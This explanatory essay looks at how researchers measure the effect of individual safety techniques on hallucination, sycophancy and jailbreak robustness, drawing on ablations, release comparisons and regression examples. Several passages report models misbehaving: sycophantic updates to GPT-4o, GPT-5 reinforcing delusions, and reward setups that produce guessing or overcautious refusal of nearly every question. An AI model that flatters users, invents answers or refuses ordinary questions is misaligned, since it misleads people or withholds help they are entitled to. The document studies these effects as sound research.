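When an analyst has results for several models, regression can estimate how errors usually change with computation. Suppose that among models without a certain technique, every tenfold increase in training computation goes with a hallucination rate per question that is 6 percentage points lower. A company then releases a model that has the technique and 30 times the computation of its predecessor. Since 30 is about 1.48 tenfold steps (log₁₀ 30), the expected fall is

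6 × 1.48 ≈ 9 points

If the rate actually fell 14 points, from 30% to 16%, about 5 points remain for the technique and everything else, including better data, longer reasoning, other changes in post-training and chance. The subtraction can also remove too much. If the larger models used to fit the line had more safety training of other kinds, some of the 6 points per step came from that training.

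The answer also depends on the form of the trend line. Suppose the last tenfold increase in computation took the error rate from 36% to 30%. The line could assume that each tenfold increase lowers the rate by 6 points, or that it lowers the rate by one-sixth. Under the second assumption, 30 times the computation would take the rate from 30% to about 23%, which leaves 7 points unexplained instead of the 5 left under the first.

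With few models, the uncertainty is larger than either figure. The 95% interval for the slope extends on each side by

*t* × σ / √*S*

where σ is the typical distance of a model from the line, *S* measures how widely the models are spread in computation, and *t* is a multiplier that grows as the number of models shrinks. Take five models spaced evenly over a hundredfold range of computation, with a σ of 2 points. Then *S* is 2.5, *t* is 3.18 and the slope is 6 ± 4 points.

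The old and new models can also each lie above or below the line by chance, which adds to the uncertainty about what remains:

| Invented example: models used to fit the line | Fall per tenfold computation | Remainder, counting uncertainty in the slope | Remainder, counting chance differences between models too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 10 points | −1 to 11 points | −6 to 16 points |
| 20 | 4.5 to 7.5 points | 3 to 7 points | −1 to 12 points |

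Even with 20 models, the remainder could be zero. Adding more models to the line would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from comparing a single pair of releases. Having several models that use the technique, ideally from different companies, would help more.

Ivanov ran such a regression with capability as the outcome. It predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its base model's loss and its release date. Across 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, these two factors explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall rate of improvement among the best open models. Despite the close fit, the 95% interval for that share is wide, from 35% to 75%.

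Among open models, roughly half of the growth in capability happened without any improvement in the base model's loss. An analyst who held only loss constant could therefore mistake the effects of that growth for the effects of safety techniques.

### When the adjustment removes the effect of the technique

Holding capability constant would remove capability growth from the comparison, but it would also remove some of the effect of any technique that works by making the model more capable. Suppose a company trains its model to check its reasoning before it answers, and this lowers the hallucination rate by 8 percentage points. Six of those points come from better reasoning, which also raises the model's capability score, and two come from the model admitting more often that it doesn't know the answer. Comparing the model with others of equal capability would leave out the six points, even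 though the technique caused them.

Comparing models with the same capability score may misrepresent a safety technique's effect. If the technique also raises the score, a model without it must have reached the same score in some other way, perhaps through a larger base model that stores more facts. The comparison then measures the technique's effect relative to that of the extra knowledge, so a useful technique can appear to do nothing or even to do harm.

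Adjusting for capability can also exaggerate a technique's benefit. A model that has learned to abstain may score lower on capability tests that count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The adjustment then compares it with weaker models, which tend to make more errors.

Statisticians avoid these errors by adjusting only for things the technique could not have affected. Pretraining loss meets this condition for any technique applied after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that later teaches a model, among other things, to be honest. Loss is less suitable for judging a change to the training data, because such a change can affect the loss itself.

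A drawback of using loss is that the remainder includes every change made after pre-training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Release dates don't help much in separating these changes because, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes, companies began using more computation per answer, more reinforcement learning and visible reasoning steps within the same few months.

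Testers can also give every model the same extra training before the test. *Training on the Test Task* (2024) reports that some models do better on MMLU and GSM8K because they have already been trained on similar tasks. After the researchers gave 53 base models the same practice on such tasks, scores closely followed training computation. A tester could likewise train old and new models on the same set of short questions, rewarding them for admitting ignorance. If this closed the gap between them, a difference in such training would be a likely cause of the original gap. But if that training was the company's safety technique, the extra training would hide its effect, so the tester should also report the original results.

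Each comparison answers a different question:

| Held equal | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How much did errors fall between the two releases? |
| Training computation | How much did they fall beyond what extra computation usually brings? |
| Pretraining loss | How much did the changes after pre-training contribute? |
| Capability score | Does the model make fewer errors than others of equal capability? |
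| Everything except the technique | How much did the technique contribute? |

A user choosing between two products needs only the answer to the first question, while a regulator who wants to know whether safety is keeping up with capability needs the answer to the fourth. A company that claims its technique caused the improvement is answering the last question, and adjusting published scores can't fully answer that one.

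Whether to adjust for loss or for capability matters especially for 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend while two capability indices did not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Until someone resolves the mismatch, an analyst who adjusts for loss will expect an unusually large fall in hallucinations from the new base models. Adjusting for capability instead predicts a more ordinary fall, which leaves more of the observed improvement to credit to safety techniques.

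## Reading controlled experiments on single techniques

An ablation compares versions of a model with and without a technique, so it directly measures an effect that adjusting published scores can only approximate. Researchers have published ablations of several safety techniques, mostly in small models. How much we can learn from each one depends on how closely the researchers matched the two versions and whether the result holds in the products people use.

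### What to keep equal and what to report

Both versions should start from the same base model and get the same amount of training. If one copy of a model trains on 10,000 extra examples of admitting ignorance, the other should train on 10,000 extra ordinary examples. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of those particular examples with the effect of more training. The test, the grader and the settings should also be the same for both.

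If a team tunes the version with its technique more carefully than the control version, the experiment will exaggerate the technique's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues give an example of undertuning from ordinary language-model training. Researchers long thought that SGD, an older training algorithm, was inherently worse for transformers than Adam, a newer one, but later work found that the right settings nearly close the gap.

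A good report gives results from several training runs, with uncertainty intervals, and includes any loss of helpfulness. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) tested R-Tuning, a method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. On school maths problems, the retrained model declined to answer 91.3% and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model had solved 83%. Wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 6.4%, so a report of error rates alone would have made the technique look successful.

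### Adding a technique or removing it

When techniques overlap, as browsing and the newer model did earlier, adding one to a bare model and removing it from a finished one give different answers. Here is an invented example:

| Techniques in the model | Hallucination rate per question |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| A only | 20% |
| B only | 22% |
| Both | 17% |

Adding A to the bare model lowers the rate by 10 points, but removing A from the finished model raises it by only 5. For B, the figures are 8 and 3. The effects of adding each technique total 18 points, more than the actual fall of 13, while the effects of removing each technique total only 8.

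For a company that uses neither technique, the relevant result is the effect of adding one. If a company wants to know how much A contributes to its finished model's safety, the effect of removing A is more relevant, although B may prevent some of the failures that A would have prevented. If researchers publish all four results, readers can calculate both effects, and the Shapley value if they want to divide credit between A and B for the 5 points that either technique alone could have removed. Testing ten techniques this way would require 1,024 versions of the model, so most papers report only a few combinations.

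### Does training reward guessing?

OpenAI argued in 2025 that models hallucinate because training and testing reward guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the argument in full. It begins with pre-training. Imagine a classifier that has to sort valid statements from errors, with equal numbers of each. Any language model can act as one if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

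base model's error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements that the model might plausibly produce. The last term, δ, is the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones for statements above the threshold, and pre-training tends to make it small. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. If even the best classifier got 10% of birthday statements wrong, a base model would therefore state a false birthday about 20% of the time or more.

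Rare facts are the hardest to classify because they follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no errors. These results apply to base models, so they don't show how many errors post-training can remove.

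The rest of the argument concerns scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that has a probability *p* of being right expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* from answering, so it should answer only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

A model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and when it is more than 75% sure if the penalty is 3. It should always guess if there is no penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed popular tests and found that the vast majority mark answers only as right or wrong.

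A small penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but deducting a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse their order.

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. Each model was identical with and without the safeguard, so the comparison isolates the safeguard's effect, although that includes the effect of using more computation per question. The result confirms that reducing hallucinations can lower a model's accuracy, but it doesn't show that companies have held back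 such safeguards for that reason.

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the reward by training two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The training method samples a group of answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Both versions got 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but abstaining scored −1 in one version and 0 in the other.

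In a group with one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the right-or-wrong reward gives both −1. Neither is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. The three-way reward scores the abstention higher than the wrong answer, so the model becomes more likely to abstain. When a group also contains a right answer, the abstention can fall below average, and the model learns to abstain less on that kind of question.

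These are the results on CRAG, a test of factual questions, as shares of all questions:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, before training | 44.5% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| No documents, right-or-wrong reward | 57.2% | 42.8% | 0.0% |
| No documents, three-way reward | 16.3% | 38.7% | 45.0% |
| With retrieved documents, before training | 43.5% | 48.8% | 7.7% |
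| With retrieved documents, right-or-wrong reward | 39.5% | 60.3% | 0.2% |
| With retrieved documents, three-way reward | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward increased hallucinations, as the argument implies. Wei and colleagues found the same on three other tests and with a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. With documents, Llama made slightly fewer errors after right-or-wrong training because it learned to find many more right answers. So a reward that encourages guessing doesn't necessarily raise the error rate if the model can learn to find the answers.

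On the test without documents, adopting the three-way reward would cut errors by 41 points for a company that previously used the right-or-wrong reward, and by 28 points for one that had done no such training.

Wei and colleagues checked their results with documents using three different graders. Three-way training reduced the error rate from 42.9%–45.3% to 18.2%–20.2%, so the choice of grader hardly matters. The loss of helpfulness varied more. Across the four tests without documents, Qwen's share of right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. The main results are single figures without intervals, but results under the two rewards differ so much that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

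*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) supports the same conclusion with maths problems that have no answer. Standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer them. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models became more cautious and lost little accuracy. At 50%, they could become worse at problems that do have answers.

### How much abstention to reward

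In another experiment with documents, Wei and colleagues changed only the score for abstaining:

| Score for abstaining | Wrong | Right | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26.9% | 57.7% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 19.4% | 56.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 50.5% | 33.7% |

Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 reduced errors by 7.5 points and right answers by about 1 point. Raising it again reduced errors by only 3.6 points and right answers by 6 points. A company that reports only its hallucination rate would have a reason to choose the last setting, even if most users preferred the middle one.

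In other conditions, a small reward for refusing can make a model refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), search agents trained from scratch with a reward of only 0.05 for refusing to answer ended up refusing 99.9% of the time. *KARL* (2026) reports that training with the three-way reward can also collapse into constant abstention, and explains why the model then can't recover. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all get the same score, so none is better than average and learning stops.

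The effect of rewarding abstention may depend on the size of the reward and of the model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models. To predict the effect of a technique described only as "rewards abstention", we therefore also need to know the size of the reward, the penalty for errors and how often the model was right to begin with.

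Accuracy on the questions a model still attempts can show whether it has learned when to abstain, because abstaining at random would leave that accuracy unchanged. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on one test and from 49.4% to 60.9% on another, so the model was mainly declining questions it would have got wrong.

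### Rewarding accurate reasoning

Some techniques reward a model for getting facts right while it reasons, as well as for its final answer. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters each. Another model split their reasoning into separate factual claims and checked each claim against an external collection of knowledge. The total reward had three parts:

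- *Format:* 1 point for laying out the response correctly, −1 otherwise.
- *Answer:* 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining, −1 for a wrong answer.
- *Facts:* the share of claims in the reasoning that the collection supported, from 0 to 1.

For one of the models, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and abstentions rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model answered 5 of the 300 test questions correctly both before and after the training, so the whole improvement came from abstaining more.

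Ren, Qiao and colleagues also trained this model with different combinations of rewards. The table gives wrong answers as a share of all questions, on SimpleQA and on a similar test in Chinese:

| Rewards used | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Format and facts | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| Format and answer | 60.7% | 41.0% |
| All three | 57.7% | 58.3% |
| All three, but abstaining scores −1 | 78.7% | 84.3% |

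On SimpleQA, adding the facts reward to the format reward raised errors by 6.7 points, but removing it from the full recipe also raised them, by 3 points. A reader who saw only one of these tests could conclude that the facts reward was harmful or helpful, depending on which one. The 3-point difference could easily be due to chance, because with 300 questions the standard error of such a difference is about 4 points if we treat the two results as independent.

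On the Chinese test, removing the facts reward from the full recipe lowered errors by 17 points. The choice of questions can't explain a drop that large, though another training run might give a different result. Together, these figures are poor evidence that checking facts in the reasoning reduces hallucinations in answers.

The evidence for rewarding abstention is much stronger. The original reward gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model gains by answering only if it is more than two-thirds sure. If abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, the model should always guess. This change alone raised the error rate on SimpleQA by 21 points, to slightly above the model's starting rate of 78.0%.

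*KnowRL* also tests Wei and colleagues' method, which doesn't reward facts in the reasoning. On SimpleQA, the method cut wrong answers from 78.0% to 61.0% in one model and from 76.3% to 56.0% in the other. A similar result from a second team using different models is better evidence than another result from the original team would be.

Sampling settings had a large effect on the measured error rates. In the results above, the model always picked its most likely next word, and the Qwen model's error rate before KnowRL training was 78.0%. When Ren, Qiao and colleagues allowed some randomness and averaged five responses, that rate was 62.5%. KnowRL training then lowered it to 48.3%, a fall of about 14 points, compared with 20 under the original settings. The change in settings alone lowered errors by 15.5 points, more than training did under the new settings, so it would be misleading to compare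 results from before and after training that used different settings.

### Moving factuality training into pre-training

The experiments so far all leave pre-training alone. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, changed it in a version of Llama 2 with 1.4 billion parameters. Ordinary pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word of existing documents. In their method, a stronger model that has already been through post-training acts as a teacher. At each step:

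1. The system splits a document into a passage and the 128 tokens (words or parts of words) that follow it.
2. The teacher can rewrite this continuation to make it safer or better written.
3. The model in training writes its own continuations.
4. The teacher judges the original, the rewrite and the model's own versions for quality, safety and factual accuracy.
5. The model learns to produce the continuations that scored best.

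Early on, the model learns mostly from the original text and the rewrites because its own attempts are poor. When Tan and colleagues used this method to continue pre-training an existing model, it scored 36.2% higher on factuality and 18.5% higher on safety, in relative terms, than with standard pre-training. When they trained a model from scratch, the safety gain was 14.4%.

The comparison with standard pre-training measures the combined effect of an earlier start, a strong teacher and the extra computation for writing and judging continuations. One of the teachers, GPT-OSS-120B, has more than 80 times as many parameters as the model it taught. To find out whether the early start matters, researchers could use the same teacher and the same amount of computation during post-training instead. They would also need to put both versions through full post-training, since that might remove the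 difference.

### Refusals: a test on a commercial training setup

OpenAI has published an unusually direct test of safe-completions, the alternative to refusal training that it used in GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a setup like that of o4-mini, one to refuse unsafe requests and the other to give safe-completions. Both models had the same architecture, pre-training data and amount of safety training, and the rest of their post-training was the same.

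The reward for safe-completions is

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a bare refusal earns little because it helps nobody. The best response to a dangerous request is therefore to explain the refusal and offer a safe alternative.

Yuan and colleagues also compared o3, which had refusal training, with gpt-5-thinking, which had safe-completions. They describe this pair as "not as clean an ablation" because the models differ in many other ways. Human reviewers rated responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had written them:

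| Human ratings | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, controlled pair | 87% | 90% |
| Safe responses, o3 and gpt-5-thinking | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful, controlled pair | 30% | 53% |
| Judged more helpful, o3 and gpt-5-thinking | 32% | 56% |

Helpfulness rose by almost the same amount in both pairs, so safe-completions can plausibly account for nearly all of GPT-5's gain in helpfulness. For safety, the difference was 3 points in the controlled pair and 5 points between the released models. If the technique worked equally well in both pairs, it would account for about three-fifths of the safety gain. That share is very uncertain, because the choice of prompts alone gives each difference a margin of error of roughly 2 points.

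Results by type of request are more informative. An automated grader assessed responses to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Between o3 and gpt-5-thinking, safety rose by 9 points on requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and by 10 points on clearly malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completions improved safety on the first kind of request but made little difference on malicious ones. Most of GPT-5's gain on malicious requests must therefore have come from other changes, or from safe-completions working better in a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues favour the second explanation, but comparing the two pairs can't show which is correct.

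Safe-completions combines new examples for the model to imitate with a new reward, and the experiment measures their combined effect. The experiment also involved only one model of each kind, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if OpenAI repeated the training.

### Sycophancy at each stage of training

A common view is that post-training causes sycophancy, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined when sycophancy appears by testing 741 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training) from 30 open models.

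Each test described something a person had done and asked whether it was morally wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same position. The user then either disagreed without giving new evidence or made a neutral remark. Huang and Cai measured sycophancy by how much more often the model abandoned its answer after the disagreement than after the neutral remark.

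In most of the models, sycophancy was present before post-training, but it appeared at different times. In Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, sycophancy jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pre-training, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding data that included instructions. In K2-Horizon 3.7B, it was present from the earliest checkpoint tested. In Apertus 8B, it was 10 points at the end of pre-training and rose to 27 when the model learned to imitate example conversations.

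Post-training then raised the measure in some models and lowered it in others, with a median change of 11 points. Ai2 made Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 7B from the same base model, and post-training lowered sycophancy in the Instruct version but raised it in the Think version. Because the base was the same, the difference must come from the two kinds of post-training, unless it is due to chance.

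Following a model through its training is weaker evidence than an ablation, because each stage changes several things. To test whether the instruction data caused the jump in Olmo 3, someone would have to repeat that stage without that data. But the timing does show that post-training isn't always the source of sycophancy, so a company can't credit a new post-training technique with reducing it unless it knows how sycophantic the base model was.

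Average scores also hid differences in which questions made a model give in. These differences came largely from post-training, and models post-trained differently from the same base often gave in on different questions. For Tülu 3 8B, results from the checkpoint just after preference training (which teaches a model to favour answers that people prefer) removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting which questions would sway the final model. Results from a sibling model with the same base removed only 19%. Testing a sibling is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model a company releases.

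### Chance differences between training runs

Two training runs of the same recipe produce different models because training involves random choices, such as the starting values of the model's parameters and the order of the examples. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how different such models are in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They used 75 open base models with about 1 billion parameters each, from three pre-training runs on each of 25 sets of training data. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which made 150 models.

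For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between their failure rates on 3,212 jailbreak prompts:

| The two models share | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Repeating pre-training with the same data changed which prompts broke the model almost as much as changing the data did. The results also help measure the bias, described earlier, in tests built from an older model's failures. A second model, pre-trained again with the same data, failed about 7% less often on the tenth of prompts that most often broke the first.

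The factors that affect how often a model fails differ from those that affect which prompts it fails on. The training data accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rates, the pre-training run for 32%, and the order of examples in post-training for 19%. Among models trained on the same data, the pre-training run therefore accounted for nearly two-thirds of the variation. Starting both versions in an ablation from the same base model removes this source of variation, but repeating the post-training is the only way to reduce the variation from example order.

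Suppose that repeated runs of the same post-training give hallucination rates with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. These are the margins of error for the effect of a technique:

| Invented example: training runs of each version | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.5 points |
| 4 | ±2.8 points |
| 16 | ±1.4 points |

Using more test questions doesn't reduce this margin. A paper can test two models on 100,000 questions and report a tiny standard error, but that error applies only to those two models. The 41-point difference that Wei and colleagues found between two rewards is larger than a margin of 5.5 points, but the 3-point difference from KnowRL's facts reward is not. The margin may be different for larger models, since Chang and colleagues tested none above 1 billion parameters.

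### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The effects may be larger, smaller or absent in a leading commercial model, and size alone may not predict which. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) studied a technique in which a model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers. A stronger "teacher" model writes examples of this reasoning, and a "student" model learns from them.

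The study combined seven teachers with six students of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters. Larger teachers gave safer answers, but they didn't consistently produce safer students. The effect on general performance also varied. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its general performance when it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. An ablation with a single teacher and student would not have shown these differences between pairs.

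Gundlach and colleagues' work on training efficiency shows how misleading small experiments can be. Their largest model had 29 million parameters. At that scale, the combined gain was the 7.9 times mentioned earlier, and most of the individual changes contributed less than a factor of 2. When they extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and included two further improvements, the combined gain was about 3,360 times:

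| Improvement | Estimated gain in efficiency at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| Balancing model size and data better | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |

Small experiments would have greatly undervalued the transformer, and they could overvalue a safety technique if it corrects mistakes that larger models don't make. Testing the technique at three or four model sizes would at least show whether its effect grows or shrinks as models get larger.

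The gains from individual techniques also don't add up to the total. Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain a 22,000-fold gain, but it was 6.5 times larger than they could account for, which leaves about 19% of the progress unexplained on a logarithmic scale. They suggest the gap could come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in their extrapolation. An account of falling hallucination rates should likewise allow for an unexplained part instead of attributing the whole fall to the techniques that someone has studied.

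The choice of baseline can create or remove a trend. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2 times when they are compared with an ordinary transformer. Similarly, a safety technique could appear to improve every year when it is tested against a model from 2022, even if it improves each year's current model by the same amount.

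### Why there are so few experiments on commercial models

OpenAI's test of safe-completions is a rare case of a leading company publishing a controlled comparison on its own commercial training setup. Companies more often support their claims by comparing releases, as OpenAI did when it credited robustness training for GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. Even researchers at large companies tend to use small open models in their published training experiments. Wei and Tan, for example, both worked with colleagues at Meta, and their teams used models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters.

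Outsiders can study a model's training in more detail when the project is open. Huang and Cai could follow Olmo 3 through its training because Ai2 had released the checkpoints. Chang and colleagues could repeat the safety training of 75 base models because the data and settings were public, and they could confirm that their main result still held when they replaced only the safety data. With closed models, outsiders can change the question, the instructions or the tools, as Kalai and colleagues did with their consistency check, but they can't repeat the training with one part missing.

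Companies publish so little partly because these experiments take a lot of computing power. To test eight techniques by removing one at a time, a company has to train nine versions of the model. Three runs of each version would take 27 rounds of post-training, and testing a technique used in pre-training would require a new base model for every run. A company with a fixed amount of computing power may prefer to use it for the next model.

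Secrecy is another reason ablations go unpublished, since competitors could learn from a table that shows which technique removed the most errors. A company may have run the experiment to decide what to include in its model and not published the results, so the lack of a published ablation doesn't mean that nobody did one.

Developers also change many things together. A new reward may need new example answers, a new grader and a revised safety policy, and removing one could leave a model that nobody would have built. In such cases it makes more sense to test the changes together, as OpenAI did with safe-completions, and to attribute the result to the combination.

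Companies gain little from publishing an experiment that shows a technique had no effect or had a drawback. If a technique reduces hallucinations but also lowers accuracy, publishing the experiment draws attention to the drop in accuracy. Academic researchers have a similar incentive to publish the methods that worked. Published effects are therefore probably larger, on average, than the effects of all the techniques companies have tried.

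Companies could improve the evidence most cheaply by testing only the techniques they credit in public, using a smaller model with the same training recipe. Three training runs with a technique and three without it would cost far less than retraining a leading model. They would show whether the technique works in that recipe and roughly how much results vary by chance, but not the size of its effect in the model that people use.

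## Comparing companies and releases when no experiment is published

Without an ablation, outsiders have to compare the models that companies happened to release. These comparisons are most informative when two versions of a model share the same base. The next best evidence is a behaviour that changes suddenly and then changes back. Comparing companies that adopted a technique at different times gives weaker evidence, and a trend within a single company is weaker still.

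### Two versions built on the same base model

When a company puts an old base model through new post-training, scale and pre-training data stay the same, so they can't explain a difference between the two versions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which it describes as the same base model with different post-training. The rate at which the model agreed with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3. If the base is the same, the new post-training caused the fall, but the comparison can't show which part of the post-training did.

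The method assumes that the two base models are identical. Outsiders can check this by comparing parameters if the models are open, but otherwise they have to rely on the company's word. The check works because the parameters of two models post-trained from the same base stay much closer to each other than those of two models pre-trained separately.

The difference also has to be larger than the chance variation between training runs. Chang and colleagues calculated that measuring a training recipe's failure rate with a standard error of 1 percentage point would take more base models, or more rounds of post-training on each, than they had. A fall of 35 points is far too large to be chance, but a difference of 2 or 3 points between a single pair of releases could be.

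The name of a technique may not even predict the direction of its effect. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. Pandey found that Zephyr 7B, which its developers made from Mistral 7B using DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral 7B. Pandey then applied DPO to two other models, using pairs chosen to discourage agreement with false claims. Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in one and from 52% to 28% in the other. So an outsider who knows only that a company adopted DPO can't tell whether to expect more sycophancy or less.

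### A sudden change that reverses

If a behaviour appears with an update and disappears when the company withdraws the update, gradual causes such as growing scale are unlikely. This assumes nothing else relevant changed in the same few days. One check is to test another model at the same times, since its behaviour should stay the same.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o's sycophantic update is the best-known case. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

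The timing is strong evidence that the update caused the problem. But OpenAI's pre-release checks did not test for sycophancy, so its account gives no rates from before, during and after the update. OpenAI also introduced a new system prompt before the rollback, so the recovery had two causes.

It is much less clear which changes in the update were responsible. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Within days it published a fuller account, with an "early assessment" that several changes may have caused the problem together, although each had looked beneficial alone. In particular, OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened the main reward,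 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Even with access to the data and the models, OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part", and its account describes no test of the update with one change left out.

This kind of bundling is routine. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and it often tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in one model. According to the timeline in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI also released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and added shopping to ChatGPT's search in the fifteen days before the rollback. Someone counting complaints about ChatGPT that month would have had trouble separating the effects of these events.

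A second reversal, unlike the first, has a comparison model. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues had a language model play a user in conversations about conspiracy theories, delusions and mania. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through OpenAI's API in early October 2025 and compared the results with mid-August results for the same 14 opening prompts from SpiralBench, an earlier test by co-author Samuel Paech. In August, GPT-5 produced about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o behaved about the same both times, so a change in the simulated user or the grader is unlikely to explain GPT-5's reversal.

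A plausible cause is OpenAI's 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, which was meant to improve its responses to users in distress, including those showing signs of delusion or mania (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Kirgis and colleagues tested the API version, which is supposed to match that model. If they ran their October tests after the update, both the timing and the kind of behaviour fit. Even then, the results would be evidence for the effect of the update as a whole, not of any one technique in it.

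### Comparing companies that adopted a technique at different times

When a technique reaches some companies before others, an analyst can use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the improvement at a company without the technique from the improvement at one that adopted it. In this invented case, only company A officially adopts the technique:

| Hallucination rate per question | Before | After | Fall |
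|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| Company B | 18% | 13% | 5 points |

Subtracting company B's 5-point fall from company A's 10-point fall gives an estimated effect of 5 points. This is right if A would also have improved by 5 points without the technique. But suppose B had quietly copied half of the technique and nothing else changed at either company. Then B's fall was half of the technique's effect, and the full effect was 10 points. The estimate is too low because it subtracts the effect of the half that B copied.

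If B copies a share *s* of the technique, and the effect is proportional to that share,

estimate = (1 − *s*) × true effect

The same published rates therefore fit several explanations:

| Share of the technique that B copied | True effect at A | Fall from other causes at both companies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 5 points |
| A quarter | 6.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Half | 10 points | 0 points |

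An analyst who doesn't know what B copied can still report that the effect is between 5 and 10 points, assuming the other changes didn't make hallucination worse. If B had copied the whole technique, the two companies should have improved equally, and difference-in-differences could not have measured the effect.

### Why copying is the rule

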